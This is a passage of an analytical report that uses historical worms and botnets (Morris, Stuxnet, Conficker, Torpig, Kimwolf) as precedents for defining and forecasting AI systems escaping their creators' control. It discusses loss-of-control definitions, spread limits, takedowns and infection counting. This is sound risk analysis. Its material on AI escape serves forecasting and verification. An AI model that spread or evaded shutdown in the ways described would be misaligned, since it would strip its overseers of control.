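# Computer worms and botnets as precedents for software beyond its creators' control

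## Worms, botnets and what it means to lose control of one

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Since 1988, several worms have spread in ways their authors could not stop, recall or limit. Engineers, courts and governments then had to work out how far each one had gone and who, if anyone, was still directing it. Forecasters now ask whether an AI system could similarly come to run where its makers can no longer shut it down, and how anyone else would know. The older cases show how outsiders have judged a program's spread and who controlled it from incomplete evidence, usually while its author was in hiding.

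### Worms, botnets and takedowns

In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) traced the word "worm" to John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox's PARC laboratory took up the word for programs that moved between machines to do useful work, so a worm need not be harmful. Spafford defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and passes a fully working version of itself to other machines, whereas a virus attaches itself to another program and does nothing until someone runs that program. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, use a slightly wider definition that includes the early email worms, many of which spread only when a recipient opened an attachment. The narrower definition is better suited to questions about control, because a program that depends on people to open it stops spreading if they no longer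 do so.

A botnet is a set of infected computers that receive instructions from whoever runs the malware (malicious software). Operators use botnets to send spam, for example, or to carry out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. The infected computers usually fetch their instructions or updates from a computer called a command server. A worm can create a botnet from the computers it infects, but worms can also spread without instructions from anyone, and operators can build botnets without worms, for instance by planting malware on web pages.

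Suppose a programmer writes a worm that guesses weak passwords and releases it on a Monday, meaning to infect a rival firm's 50 computers. The firm shares a network with its suppliers, and by Friday the worm is on 400 computers. Every hour, each of them contacts a command server at a web address the programmer has rented. On Saturday the programmer uses the server to order them to send spam. A security company notices the spam, finds the address in the worm's code and persuades the company that rented it out to hand it over.

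That last step is a takedown, an organised attempt to cut a botnet off from its operators by seizing servers or domains (web addresses) or arresting people. The 400 computers now connect to a sinkhole, a machine belonging to the security company that logs their connections and sends no orders. But all 400 are still infected, and the worm can keep guessing passwords because it never needed orders to copy itself. Removing it from each machine, known as cleanup, is a separate job that falls largely to owners who may not know that anything is wrong.

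Cleaning up infected machines can take years longer than cutting off the attackers' control. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected with the Conficker worm six years after defenders began redirecting its traffic to sinkholes, and long after the attackers had abandoned it.

### Forecasting questions and what strangers can check

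A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. People answer with probabilities, and when the date arrives someone resolves the question, in the simplest case by declaring the answer yes or no. The resolution criteria are the written conditions for that decision. They must be clear enough that hundreds of forecasters who have never met are predicting the same event, and that someone who had no part in writing the question can resolve it years later.

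Metaculus, a large forecasting website, asks in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* for resolution criteria that leave little room for discretion. Writers should define their terms, name authoritative sources and say what happens if a source disappears. The site generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. It also recommends asking whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria had been met, a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Its examples of questions that struggle to pass include "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant could see everything the AI did and still not know what counts as a goal.

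Criteria can fail by being too vague or by being precise about the wrong thing. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes an example of each. The first is a 2016 bet about restaurants selling dishes made from cultured animal products for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the dispute went to an arbiter. The second is a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the question resolved as "no" because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

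There is no agreed definition of an AI system being beyond its creators' control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, collected definitions of AI loss of control from laws, expert statements and research reports, and found that they differ even on whether control can be regained. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, refers to systems outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers much less severe cases, including a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. That wording would arguably cover a customer-service chatbot that started giving medical advice.

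The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), uses a stricter definition. One or more general-purpose systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition is clearer, although it gives no figure for "extremely costly". How a question resolves can also depend on whether it refers to "anyone's control" or "its creators' control". If a thief copies an AI model and runs it on rented computers, the model is beyond its creators' control but under the thief's.

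Even with a settled definition, outsiders cannot directly see most of the relevant facts, such as what the creators intended, whether they can still send the system instructions, or whether a copy is sitting on a disconnected disk. Asking the creators is a poor substitute. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against criteria that depend on a person or group saying particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vague ones, and a company that may have lost control of its product is under great pressure. Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial and very challenging, and leaves it outside the scope of a framework for responding to such incidents. The same paper suggests that catastrophic cases may often be much easier to verify than lesser ones. This is plausible, but it does little to help forecasters, who want a question to resolve before the catastrophe.

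It is also hard to say when control has been lost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the danger by levels, the highest being a fundamental compromise of control in which corrective measures no longer work, and expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If so, there may be no day on which the answer changes from no to yes, and whoever writes the question has to choose a level and defend the choice. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* is about shutdowns prompted by power-seeking behaviour, so its answer depends on a specific act, someone switching a system off, though people might argue about the motive. But a "yes" would mean that people had successfully exercised control, and there would be no such act to record if nobody could switch the system off.

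Malware investigators have worked under much the same conditions, because the people who write malware hide or lie. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a US government-funded study of the defence against Conficker, noted that nobody had publicly identified the worm's author and that researchers still disagreed about the botnet's purpose. But researchers could capture a copy of the worm, work out which addresses it would contact, register those addresses first and log the incoming connections. Other people could check each of those findings without the author's cooperation, and a resolution criterion should be checkable in the same way.

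### Four losses under one word

"Control" covers several abilities, and an author can lose one while keeping the others. The most visible is control over how far a program spreads. Stuxnet, a worm designed to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, reached computers in many other countries. Command is the ability to send instructions to running copies. Defenders took most of it away from Conficker's author while millions of machines stayed infected. Recall is the ability to stop or remove every running copy. The Morris worm's author gave it up on releasing the worm because, as Spafford observed, the code contained no mechanism to halt the spread. Mirai's creators lost control over who could alter their code when one of them published it and other people began building their own variants.

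In the invented case, the programmer had lost control of the spread by Friday, when the worm was on 350 computers it was never meant to reach. The programmer could still command the worm on Saturday, when the order to send spam went out, but lost that ability with the takedown. It is less clear whether the programmer could have recalled the worm. If it could delete itself on command, the programmer could have removed it from every machine that was switched on and calling in, until the address changed hands. The takedown would then have taken away the programmer's best means of cleaning up as well as the means of doing further harm. Nobody else had yet altered the code.

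These distinctions also clarify some of the disagreement over what counts as losing control of AI. A definition that requires a system to be outside anyone's control excludes every Mirai variant with a working operator, even if Mirai's creators had no control over it. If operating beyond the intended scope is enough, Stuxnet's wider spread would count, even if its creators could still have sent it commands.

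A botnet is useful to its operator because the operator controls it, which is an obvious objection to treating botnets as precedents for software beyond its creators' control. Halstead and Righetti define a botnet as a network of computers "controlled by an attacker". The malware's creator takes control of the machines from their owners and gains power with each new infection. A large infection count alone therefore does not show that anyone has lost control of the software. Similarly, a company that runs a million copies of an AI model in its own data centres may be able to stop them all.

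The number of machines a botnet has infected does not show who can give them orders. Srizbi, a botnet that sent a large share of the world's spam in 2008, is an example. According to the Rendon Group, Srizbi's operators lost their command servers when the authorities acted against the facility that housed them. The security firm FireEye then registered the addresses that the infected machines would try next. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford to continue and the operators regained control.

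The objection is right about infection counts, but the precedents are still useful. A count is informative when combined with other evidence, such as evidence of what the author meant to infect or whether the machines can still receive commands. A million infected computers are a weapon if their operator can direct them, but if nobody can and they keep infecting others, they come much closer to what people fear from an AI system that no one can shut down.

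### The cases and the order of the work

The Morris worm began spreading on 2 November 1988 and reached thousands of computers, slowing many of them to a halt as copies piled up. Both its code and a court record survive, so we can compare what the program did with what its author said he wanted.

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, which it joined into a botnet. Sinkholes, the servers defenders used to receive the botnet's traffic, kept recording connections from infected computers for years after the worm's author had lost most of the ability to command it. Conficker is therefore the best-documented case of a botnet that was taken down while the computers in it remained infected.

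Stuxnet was discovered in 2010, after it had interfered with the speed of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Its creators had written limits on spreading into the code, so investigators have evidence of how far it was meant to spread, which they can compare with where it was eventually found.

Mirai emerged in 2016 and took over cameras, routers and other household devices by trying factory-set passwords, then used the devices for denial-of-service attacks. Its source code became public within months, so the name Mirai came to cover many botnets with different operators, which complicates any count.

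Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, are relevant alongside these four. Both made data unusable on computers in many countries, and they provide much of the evidence on how outsiders can halt an outbreak and how much an outbreak costs.

The first step in judging whether someone lost control of a worm or botnet is to compare what its author meant it to do with where it went. Morris and Stuxnet offer the fullest evidence for this comparison. The second step is to count the infected machines, which is hard because one computer can appear under many internet addresses. A count makes it possible to assess whether a takedown worked, as defenders did with Conficker, and to distinguish botnets that share published code, as with Mirai. The next steps are to examine how outsiders stop the spread, what the damage costs, and how an outbreak is publicly declared and attributed. These steps supply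 tests to try on AI, starting with what AI systems have already done that resembles a worm. The remaining questions are which tests carry over and whether a single set of criteria can give sensible answers for both the old outbreaks and AI systems.

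## Showing that software went further than its authors meant: Morris and Stuxnet

It is usually easier to find evidence of what a worm did than of what its author wanted, because worms leave traces on the machines they reach. The Morris worm's author stood trial, and a court described his aims. Stuxnet's authors have never testified, so investigators have had to infer their aims from the code and from a log of earlier infections that each copy carried.

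### What Morris wanted

In autumn 1988 Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely while using little computing time and attracting no attention. He released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

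Morris meant the worm to spread widely and had no list of target machines, so the number of infected computers could not by itself show that the worm had exceeded his intentions. According to the court, he underestimated how often the worm would copy itself onto machines that already had it. The extra copies slowed those machines down and revealed the worm's presence.

The evidence that Morris did not intend the damage is not conclusive. Spafford, writing before any court had ruled, noted that the program contained nothing designed to destroy data, but argued that nobody could work out the author's motive from its behaviour. He thought the author might have meant to clog the internet. The appeal ruling does not quite settle the matter, because the court held that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris intentionally accessed computers without authorisation, not that he intended the harm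 that followed. The jury could therefore convict him without deciding whether he had meant to crash anything. The best evidence that he had not is in the code, which includes an elaborate routine for preventing the pile-up that occurred.

### How one copy in seven filled a machine

When a new copy of the worm started running, it tried to contact any copy already on the same machine. If one answered, the two exchanged random numbers to decide at random which should quit. If the worm had relied on this check alone and the check had worked perfectly, a machine would have kept one copy however many times the worm reinfected it.

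Morris worried that defenders would program their machines to answer falsely that they already had the worm, so he made one copy in seven, chosen at random, skip the check. These copies could never lose the coin toss, and Spafford called them "immortal". The Second Circuit describes the rule slightly differently. It says the worm duplicated itself every seventh time a machine answered that it already had a copy. The programmers who reconstructed the source code found that the worm made the random choice before it asked anything. Over many infections, the two versions have much the same effect.

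Suppose a machine has one copy, which is listening for others, and 70 more arrive over the next hour. On average, 60 of them run the check. Each time, one of the two copies is set to quit, leaving a single listening copy. The other 10 skip the check and stay, so the machine has 11 copies. In general, *n* arrivals leave about 1 + *n*/7.

The copies accumulate faster in the second hour, because each one also attacks other machines. If the neighbouring machines have filled up in the same way and every copy attacks at the same rate, 770 copies now arrive instead of 70, and 110 of them stay, bringing the total to 121. This is a simplification, but Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, the analysis by a team at MIT, also concluded that a machine with several copies would spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to their number.

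Morris misjudged how often the worm would reach each machine. Shutting a computer down killed the worm, and the Second Circuit notes that computers were typically shut down every week or two. At seven arrivals a week, a machine shut down weekly would have built up only about two copies. But Spafford's chronology records more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours on one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department, all from computers at Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 immortal copies would have been running by morning.

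The worm had other faults besides the one-in-seven rule. In *A Tour of the Worm*, a University of Utah analysis, Seeley explains that a copy that had lost the coin toss could do much more work before it quit, including attacking other machines. New copies also started without their parent's list of infected machines, so they tried to infect the parent's machine again. Eichin and Rochlis found that the check tended to fail when several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, or when the machine was too busy to reply in time. The check therefore became less reliable as copies accumulated on a machine. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, although none of these analyses measured how much each fault contributed.

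Seeley's log of the main computer science machine at Utah shows how quickly this happened. On a normal evening the machine averaged 0.5 to 2 jobs waiting to run. An hour and 12 minutes after the worm arrived, the average was 16, and five minutes later the machine reached its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. An administrator killed all the copies he could find, but 21 minutes later reinfection had pushed the average to 27, and he soon shut the machine down.

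Records like this one are better evidence that the worm exceeded its author's intentions than any count of infected machines. Someone who wants a program to go unnoticed does not want it to take over the whole computer. Comparing what the author wanted with what the worm did would show this even if it had reached only 50 machines.

### The report that failed and the warning that came late

The worm also contained code to report back. Each new copy had a one-in-fifteen chance of trying to send a single byte to a machine at Berkeley called ernie. The attempt always failed because the code set up one kind of network connection and then used a command meant for another. If the code had worked and Morris had been watching ernie, he could have estimated the worm's spread by multiplying the number of messages by 15, so 100 messages would have suggested about 1,500 new copies.

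Morris may not have wanted the information. Spafford suggested that the worm's author might have planned to run a monitoring program on ernie, but knew of no evidence for one. Seeley reported that administrators at Berkeley never found a program listening for the messages, and mentioned that the routine might have been a decoy to draw attention away from the author's own machine. Even with the messages, Morris could only have watched the number of infections rise, because he had no way to stop the worm.

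When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 am Eastern time on 3 November, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list used by network engineers that there might be a virus loose on the internet, and listed three steps for stopping it. One step concerned a flaw in the finger program, which looked up information about users. According to Eichin and Rochlis, nobody else was known to have identified that flaw at the time.

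The warning was useful, but almost nobody saw it in time. A mail relay on its route had been shut down to fight the worm. The routing record that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce shows the message reaching their part of MIT just before 6 am on 5 November, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. By then programmers at Berkeley and MIT had analyzed the worm and published fixes. Berkeley's first fix had gone out less than two and a half hours after Sudduth's message.

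Even a prompt warning would not have recalled the worm, because administrators would still have had to follow the instructions on each machine. Some never did, or missed a copy. Spafford reported that network monitors were still recording infection attempts in early December.

The warning supports Morris's account of his intent. Sending it was risky because its details pointed to someone who knew the worm's author. But Morris acted only after the worm was visibly out of control, and someone who had wanted a smaller disruption might have done the same. The warning therefore shows that the worm had gone further than he wanted by that night, but not that he had wanted no disruption at all.

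### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Accounts of the Morris worm often say that it infected 6,000 computers. Eichin and Rochlis trace the number to a television interview at MIT on the evening of 3 November. Two of the people responsible for MIT's computing said that the internet had about 60,000 host computers, a figure from a talk at an engineering meeting the month before, and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's 2,000 hosts. Eichin and Rochlis describe that rate as "a pure guess". Some journalists explained that the same rate across the whole internet would mean as many as 6,000 infected machines, but others reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000.

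In *The Submarine*, an essay about public relations, the programmer Paul Graham (2005) says he was present when the number was "cooked up". By his account, someone guessed that about 60,000 computers were on the internet and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. He presents both numbers as guesses, whereas the MIT account gives a source for the 60,000. Both accounts agree that nobody had counted the infected machines. Graham adds that nobody could count them afterwards, because the remedy was to reboot them, which destroyed all traces of the worm.

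One campus was a poor basis for estimating the internet, even if the guess about MIT was right. The worm could infect only two makes of computer running particular versions of the Unix operating system, and some places had many more of these than others. Spafford's chronology records that at SRI, a research institute in California, between a third and a half of more than 120 machines were infected. The worm also attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania, where none were susceptible.

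Other estimates are mostly lower. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and computer security expert who helped to fight the worm, surveyed the network and put the number at about 2,000. A survey deserves more weight than an extrapolation from a guess, but Stoll's figure is hard to reconcile with a message from Stanford, quoted by Eichin and Rochlis, that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that is literally true, more than 1,250 of Stoll's 2,000 were at one university. In his first report, Spafford wrote that the worm had affected less than 5% of machines, or fewer than 3,000. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, citing "some estimates".

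An estimate in the low thousands seems reasonable for the number of machines the Morris worm infected, but the evidence does not allow much more precision. Press coverage would have supported answering "yes" to a forecasting question about whether a worm would infect more than 5,000 machines in 1988, but that coverage relied on a guess made to a television crew.

### The limits in Stuxnet's code

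Stuxnet's authors wanted to reach industrial controllers that they could not attack directly over the internet. These controllers take their programs from ordinary Windows computers, which engineers often keep off any network. In a detailed dossier of February 2011, the security company Symantec concluded that the authors used a self-copying program to cross this gap. The worm could spread through an organisation's local network and then travel on a USB stick to a computer with no network connection.

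The code restricted this spread in several ways. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. By default, an infected computer copied the worm onto USB sticks only for the first 21 days after infection. The worm spread over local networks but did not search the wider internet for computers to infect. It would stop infecting machines after a built-in date. It sabotaged only controllers with a particular configuration, so on most computers it did little except hide, spread and report to its command servers.

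These restrictions suggest that the authors wanted to keep the worm from spreading indefinitely, but a limit on each USB stick does not limit the total. If every infected computer passes the worm to one new stick, and every stick infects three more computers, the worm can keep spreading without any stick exceeding its limit. One computer leads to three, then nine, then 27, and the tenth round alone adds 59,049. Stuxnet could therefore infect a huge number of computers while working as written, so the size of the outbreak does not prove that it malfunctioned.

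Stuxnet's creators also made the worm spread more aggressively over time. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an early version that spread only by infecting project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. It reached new computers when people shared those files by USB stick or email. The June 2009 version could also spread through shared network folders and flaws in Windows, among other routes. The March 2010 version exploited another flaw that let the worm run as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected stick. McDonald and colleagues took the changes as a sign that the early version had not fully achieved what the attackers wanted.

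People who add new ways for a worm to spread must expect it to reach more computers, but Stuxnet's creators may still have misjudged how many. Symantec wrote in its dossier that the infections outside the target were probably unintentional side effects, but also that the attackers may have considered them necessary for reaching the target.

Stuxnet's authors had some ability to intervene. Infected computers with internet access contacted one of two command servers, from which the authors could send new code, and Stuxnet could uninstall itself. In principle, they could have used the servers to remove it from many machines until defenders redirected the servers' addresses. Symantec detected no new code coming from the attackers, but it began monitoring the traffic only on 20 July 2010, so it could have missed an earlier attempt. Copies on isolated networks were harder to reach because someone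 had to carry an update in before the infected machines could pass it to each other.

### A year or more without discovery

VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. Symantec's earliest sample at the time of its dossier was from June 2009, which suggested that the worm had been spreading for about a year, but the true period was longer. According to McDonald and colleagues, someone submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and nobody recognised it as Stuxnet until Symantec found it years later.

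Stuxnet was difficult to notice because it hid its files, and some of its components were signed with stolen certificates, so they looked like legitimate software. It also hid its changes to the controllers from the engineers who operated them. The Morris worm was noticed within hours because it overloaded machines, but a worm without that fault can evidently run for years. A forecasting question about whether a worm designed to sabotage industrial equipment would be spreading by the end of 2009 would have been incorrectly resolved as "no".

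### What the logs recorded

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time, the computer's name and the name of its network domain to a log inside itself. The domain name often identifies the organisation that owns the computer. The new copy kept the entries from earlier infections, so any captured sample contained a record of the chain of machines that led to it.

Investigators could work out a family tree of infections by comparing chains. Suppose one sample lists computers A, B and C, and another lists A, B and D. The worm must have started at A, spread to B, and then spread from there to C and D separately. The two samples therefore reveal four infections, including two on computers that nobody examined.

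Symantec reconstructed about 12,000 Stuxnet infections from 3,280 samples and traced them all to ten initial infections at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. The attackers struck in three waves. They infected four of the organisations in June and July 2009, one of those four again in March 2010, and two of the earlier targets plus the fifth organisation in April and May 2010. One of the initial infections came only 12 hours after the attackers finished building that version of the program.

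The 12,000 infections were spread across 1,800 domain names, so Stuxnet had travelled far beyond the five organisations where it started. Symantec attributed this to those organisations' collaboration with partners.

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had used traffic to Stuxnet's command servers to identify about 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran, and had seen connections from more than 155 countries. This count missed computers that could not reach the servers. Symantec also stopped seeing new infections in Iran on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections. Even so, about 40,000 of the identified computers were outside Iran, the target country, and most of those inside it must have had nothing to do with uranium enrichment.

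### Did Stuxnet escape from Natanz?

In 2012 the *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Stuxnet had escaped from the Natanz enrichment plant because of a programming error. According to this account, an engineer connected a computer to the centrifuges' control system, and the worm spread to it. The engineer later left the plant and connected the computer to the internet, and the worm failed to detect that it was outside Natanz and began to copy itself around the world.

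The logs suggest a different route. The infections that Symantec traced began at the five organisations, which researchers at the security company Kaspersky later identified as Iranian industrial companies rather than the plant itself. The attackers seem to have infected companies likely to do business with Natanz and relied on the worm to spread from them to the plant. It would have spread to those companies' other customers and partners in the same way. If so, Stuxnet could have turned up elsewhere without escaping from Natanz, because it started outside the plant.

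The code also fits poorly with part of the newspaper's story. Symantec found that Stuxnet spread only within local networks or through files and USB sticks. So connecting one infected laptop to the internet would not have been enough to spread it around the world, although the laptop could have infected others on an office network.

The timing of the infections only weakly supports the idea that an error made Stuxnet spread too freely. The March 2010 version accounted for 69% of the infections that Symantec traced, as one might expect if that version contained such an error. But the April 2010 version was almost identical and accounted for far fewer. It had less time to spread before the discovery, and Symantec also suggested that the March attack might have entered through a less secure part of the organisation, or that the small share of samples recovered had distorted the figures.

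The two accounts have different implications for control. If an error let the worm out of Natanz, its authors had expected to contain it and lost control of its spread at a particular time, for a particular reason. If they released it at outside companies, they chose a delivery method that was bound to infect bystanders. They could not choose which bystanders or recall the copies on isolated machines, but they may have accepted a wide spread in advance. It would then be hard to say that the worm went further than they meant, even though it spread far beyond its target.

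The logs are the stronger evidence about where the worm started, because they recorded infections as they happened and other researchers with samples could check them. But they are incomplete, since the 12,000 infections Symantec traced amount to only about an eighth of the roughly 100,000 computers it saw contacting the command servers, and nothing suggests the samples were randomly selected. Some entries may also have the wrong time, because they relied on each computer's own clock. McDonald and colleagues noted that other versions of Stuxnet are known to exist but have never been recovered, and one of those could have contained the error the officials described.

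The logs also do not rule out that the worm entered Natanz from a supplier and later left on an engineer's laptop, adding to an outbreak already under way. Symantec's dossier identifies the five organisations only by letter and does not list the other domains, so readers cannot check whether any of the chains passed through the plant.

Above all, a log of infected computers cannot show what Stuxnet's authors expected. The officials who spoke to the newspaper may have known, but they were anonymous and had reasons to describe an embarrassing result as an accident, or to blame someone else for it. Without testimony that others can check, the evidence supports only the claim that Stuxnet infected tens of thousands of computers unconnected with its target. A forecasting question about whether it would spread beyond the target could have resolved as "yes" in 2010 on Symantec's figures, but a question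 about whether it would spread further than its authors intended would still be open.

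## Counting infected machines

A forecaster can ask how many machines a worm will infect without knowing what its author wanted, but the number is hard to measure. Investigators rarely get to examine the machines, so they have to estimate how many computers sent the messages they receive from internet addresses. Published figures for Conficker in 2009 range from about 200,000 to 223 million, mostly because people counted different things.

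### What each method can detect

A sinkhole's log contains few false entries, because computers without the malware rarely have reason to contact the sinkhole. It omits infected machines that are switched off, are behind a firewall that blocks the outgoing connection, or contact a server the defenders do not control. Sinkholes also break down, as Conficker's did for hours at a time and once for several weeks. Asghari and colleagues had to remove the resulting dips from their data, which otherwise would have looked like huge numbers of machines recovering and then being reinfected.

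A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) describes it as address space with little or no legitimate traffic, which makes anything that arrives there suspicious. A worm that looks for victims by trying addresses at random will eventually try one in the block. How long that takes depends on the size of the block.

The worms scanned 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. A telescope with 256 addresses (2^8) receives one random scan in 2^24, or about one in 16.8 million. If an infected machine sends 10 scans a second, the telescope receives one from it about every 19 days. A telescope with 2^24 addresses receives one scan in 256, or one from the same machine about every 26 seconds. CAIDA, a research group in San Diego that runs a telescope of this larger size, says that it generally detects such a machine within 30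 seconds of infection. The wait varies, though, and the chance of receiving at least one scan is about 69% within 30 seconds and 95% within about 77 seconds.

A large and a small network telescope both recorded Conficker's first day, 21 November 2008. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, counted 114,911 addresses scanning the San Diego telescope in the busiest hour. Irwin, in *A Network Telescope perspective of the Conficker outbreak*, used a block of 256 addresses in South Africa and counted just over 250 an hour by the end of the day. Yet over four years Irwin's telescope logged about 4 million addresses scanning for the kind of Windows service that Conficker attacked, 95% of them after the worm appeared. A small telescope can record a large total if it runs for long enough, but it is a poor guide to how many machines are infected at any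 one time.

The arithmetic also assumes that the worm scans the whole internet at random, which Conficker did not do. Aben reported that two of the 32 binary digits in the addresses it tried never changed, probably because of a bug, so its random scans could reach only a quarter of the internet. A telescope outside that quarter would have received none of these scans, and one entirely inside it would have received four times as many as expected.

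Network telescopes do not reply to the machines that contact them, so they never receive the malware itself. Irwin inferred that the scans came from Conficker by comparing details such as packet size and the timing of repeated attempts with traffic captured from infected machines. Without a reply, there is also no confirmation that the sender's address is real. On 1 October 2008, seven weeks before Conficker appeared, 3,476 addresses scanned Irwin's telescope within 15 hours, and Irwin suspected that someone had forged many of them.

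In some botnets, infected machines pass updates directly to each other over a peer-to-peer network. An investigator can crawl the network by joining it, asking each machine for the addresses of others, and continuing until no new ones turn up. Crawling misses machines that do not accept incoming connections and those infected with versions of the malware that do not use the network. Crawlers of Storm, an earlier botnet, also overcounted because uninfected computers used the same network and other people deliberately filled it with false entries.

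In an internet-wide scan, investigators contact every public address and look for a reply that marks a device as infected. They can find infected devices that have never attacked anyone, but they miss those behind a home router. They may also count healthy devices as infected if those devices give the same reply.

Antivirus programs run on the machine itself, so they can identify malware and report it, and the companies that make them do not have to guess how many computers share an address. But their customers are not a random sample of computer owners, and to estimate a worldwide total, a company has to extrapolate from them to people who use another product or none. Conficker disabled popular antivirus products, so the machines it had taken over were among the least likely to report it. A program that blocks a worm on arrival may also report a detection, even though the machine never became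 infected.

### Why addresses are not machines

Apart from antivirus reports, these methods mostly produce lists of IP addresses. Many internet providers give home customers a new address every day or every time they reconnect, so one infected computer can appear on the list many times. An office may connect hundreds of computers through a single address, so all its infected computers appear as one. These errors have opposite effects on the count, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

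Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details and passwords, gave researchers a rare chance to count infected machines. In January 2009 they registered web addresses that the machines were due to contact and received their connections for ten days, until the operators sent out an update that changed the addresses. Each machine sent a number calculated from its hard disk, so the team could recognise it even after its IP address had changed. During those ten days 1,247,642 IP addresses contacted the team's server, but they belonged to only about 182,800 machines, so counting IP addresses would have overstated the botnet's size almost sevenfold.

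To count the machines, the team started with the 180,835 different identification numbers it saw. In 2,079 cases, the same number arrived with conflicting details, such as a different version of Windows or a different country setting. The team counted each combination as a separate machine, which raised the total to 182,914. It then removed 40 that appeared to be simulated computers, which researchers use to study malware, and 74 that had sent requests Torpig could not have produced.

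The ratio of addresses to infected machines varied widely between countries, so dividing every address count by seven would not give accurate totals. The team logged 13 addresses for each infected machine in Germany but only three in the United States. Italy had the most addresses, followed by Germany, but the United States had the most infected machines, with more than twice as many as Germany. One computer used 694 addresses in the ten days. Address counts could also be too low. One group of 9,336 machines on private networks shared just 2,753 addresses.

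The error also grew with the length of the period. Within an hour, the number of addresses exceeded the number of machines by only about 1%, because each machine called in every 20 minutes and few changed address that quickly. Over a day, the two counts differed by 36.5%. New addresses appeared at a steady rate of about 4,700 an hour throughout the ten days, but the team saw more than three-quarters of the new machines in the first two days. A cumulative count of addresses will therefore keep rising even if a botnet has stopped growing.

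An hourly count leaves out every computer that is switched off. On average, about 48,500 Torpig machines were online at once, roughly a quarter of the ten-day total. The hourly average is more useful for judging how large an attack the operators could launch at a given moment, while the ten-day total is closer to the number of machines that need cleaning.

Asghari and colleagues used average hourly counts for Conficker so that they could compare countries fairly. When they counted German addresses over longer periods, up to a week, the total climbed steeply because German providers typically changed customers' addresses every 24 hours. The Dutch total rose much more slowly because customers in the Netherlands could keep an address for months. The researchers excluded India, where providers put many customers behind shared addresses, because they had no clear way to correct for this.

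Researchers can partly correct a count taken over a longer period if they know how often providers change addresses. In a simplified example from TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at NDSS 2023*, if a provider changes addresses every 24 hours, seven addresses seen over seven days are probably one machine. The same reasoning works fairly well on the Torpig data. Germany had 325,816 addresses in ten days, and dividing by ten gives about 32,600 machines. The true figure was 24,413, so the corrected estimate is a third too high, while the raw count was about 13 times the true figure.

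Newer botnets have the same problem. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reports that 74% of the addresses that the large botnet Aisuru used for attacks in autumn 2025 were active for two days or less. In December 2025, Chinese security researchers at XLab took over a domain used by Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that between 1.36 million and 1.83 million addresses contacted the domain on each of three days, and 2.7 million different addresses did so over all three.

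XLab warned readers not to treat 2.7 million addresses as 2.7 million devices, but still concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. Its main reasons were that XLab controlled only some of the botnet's domains and that devices in different time zones were not all online together. Both are good reasons to think the sinkhole missed many devices. But some devices will have changed address during the busiest day and been counted more than once, so 1.8 million is less conservative than XLab suggested.

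In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice said that four botnets, including Kimwolf and Aisuru, had infected more than three million devices. XLab had found that those two coexisted on the same batch of devices in autumn 2025, so adding separate counts for the four botnets could count some devices twice.

### Conficker's rival totals

In April 2009, Prince (2009) asked in *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* whether the security industry had exaggerated the number of machines infected by the Conficker worm. Companies had estimated as many as 9 million. The Russian security company Kaspersky had just found 200,652 addresses in the worm's peer-to-peer network, about 2% of the highest estimate. The Conficker Working Group, the coalition of companies and researchers that ran the defence, reported 4.6 million infections, according to Computerwoche's *Conficker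 group says worm 4.6 million strong*, and about 3.6 million by the time of Prince's article.

| Figure | Unit and method | When |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 million | Infections, as estimated by security companies | By April 2009 |
| 4.6 million | Addresses calling the Working Group's sinkholes | 2009 |
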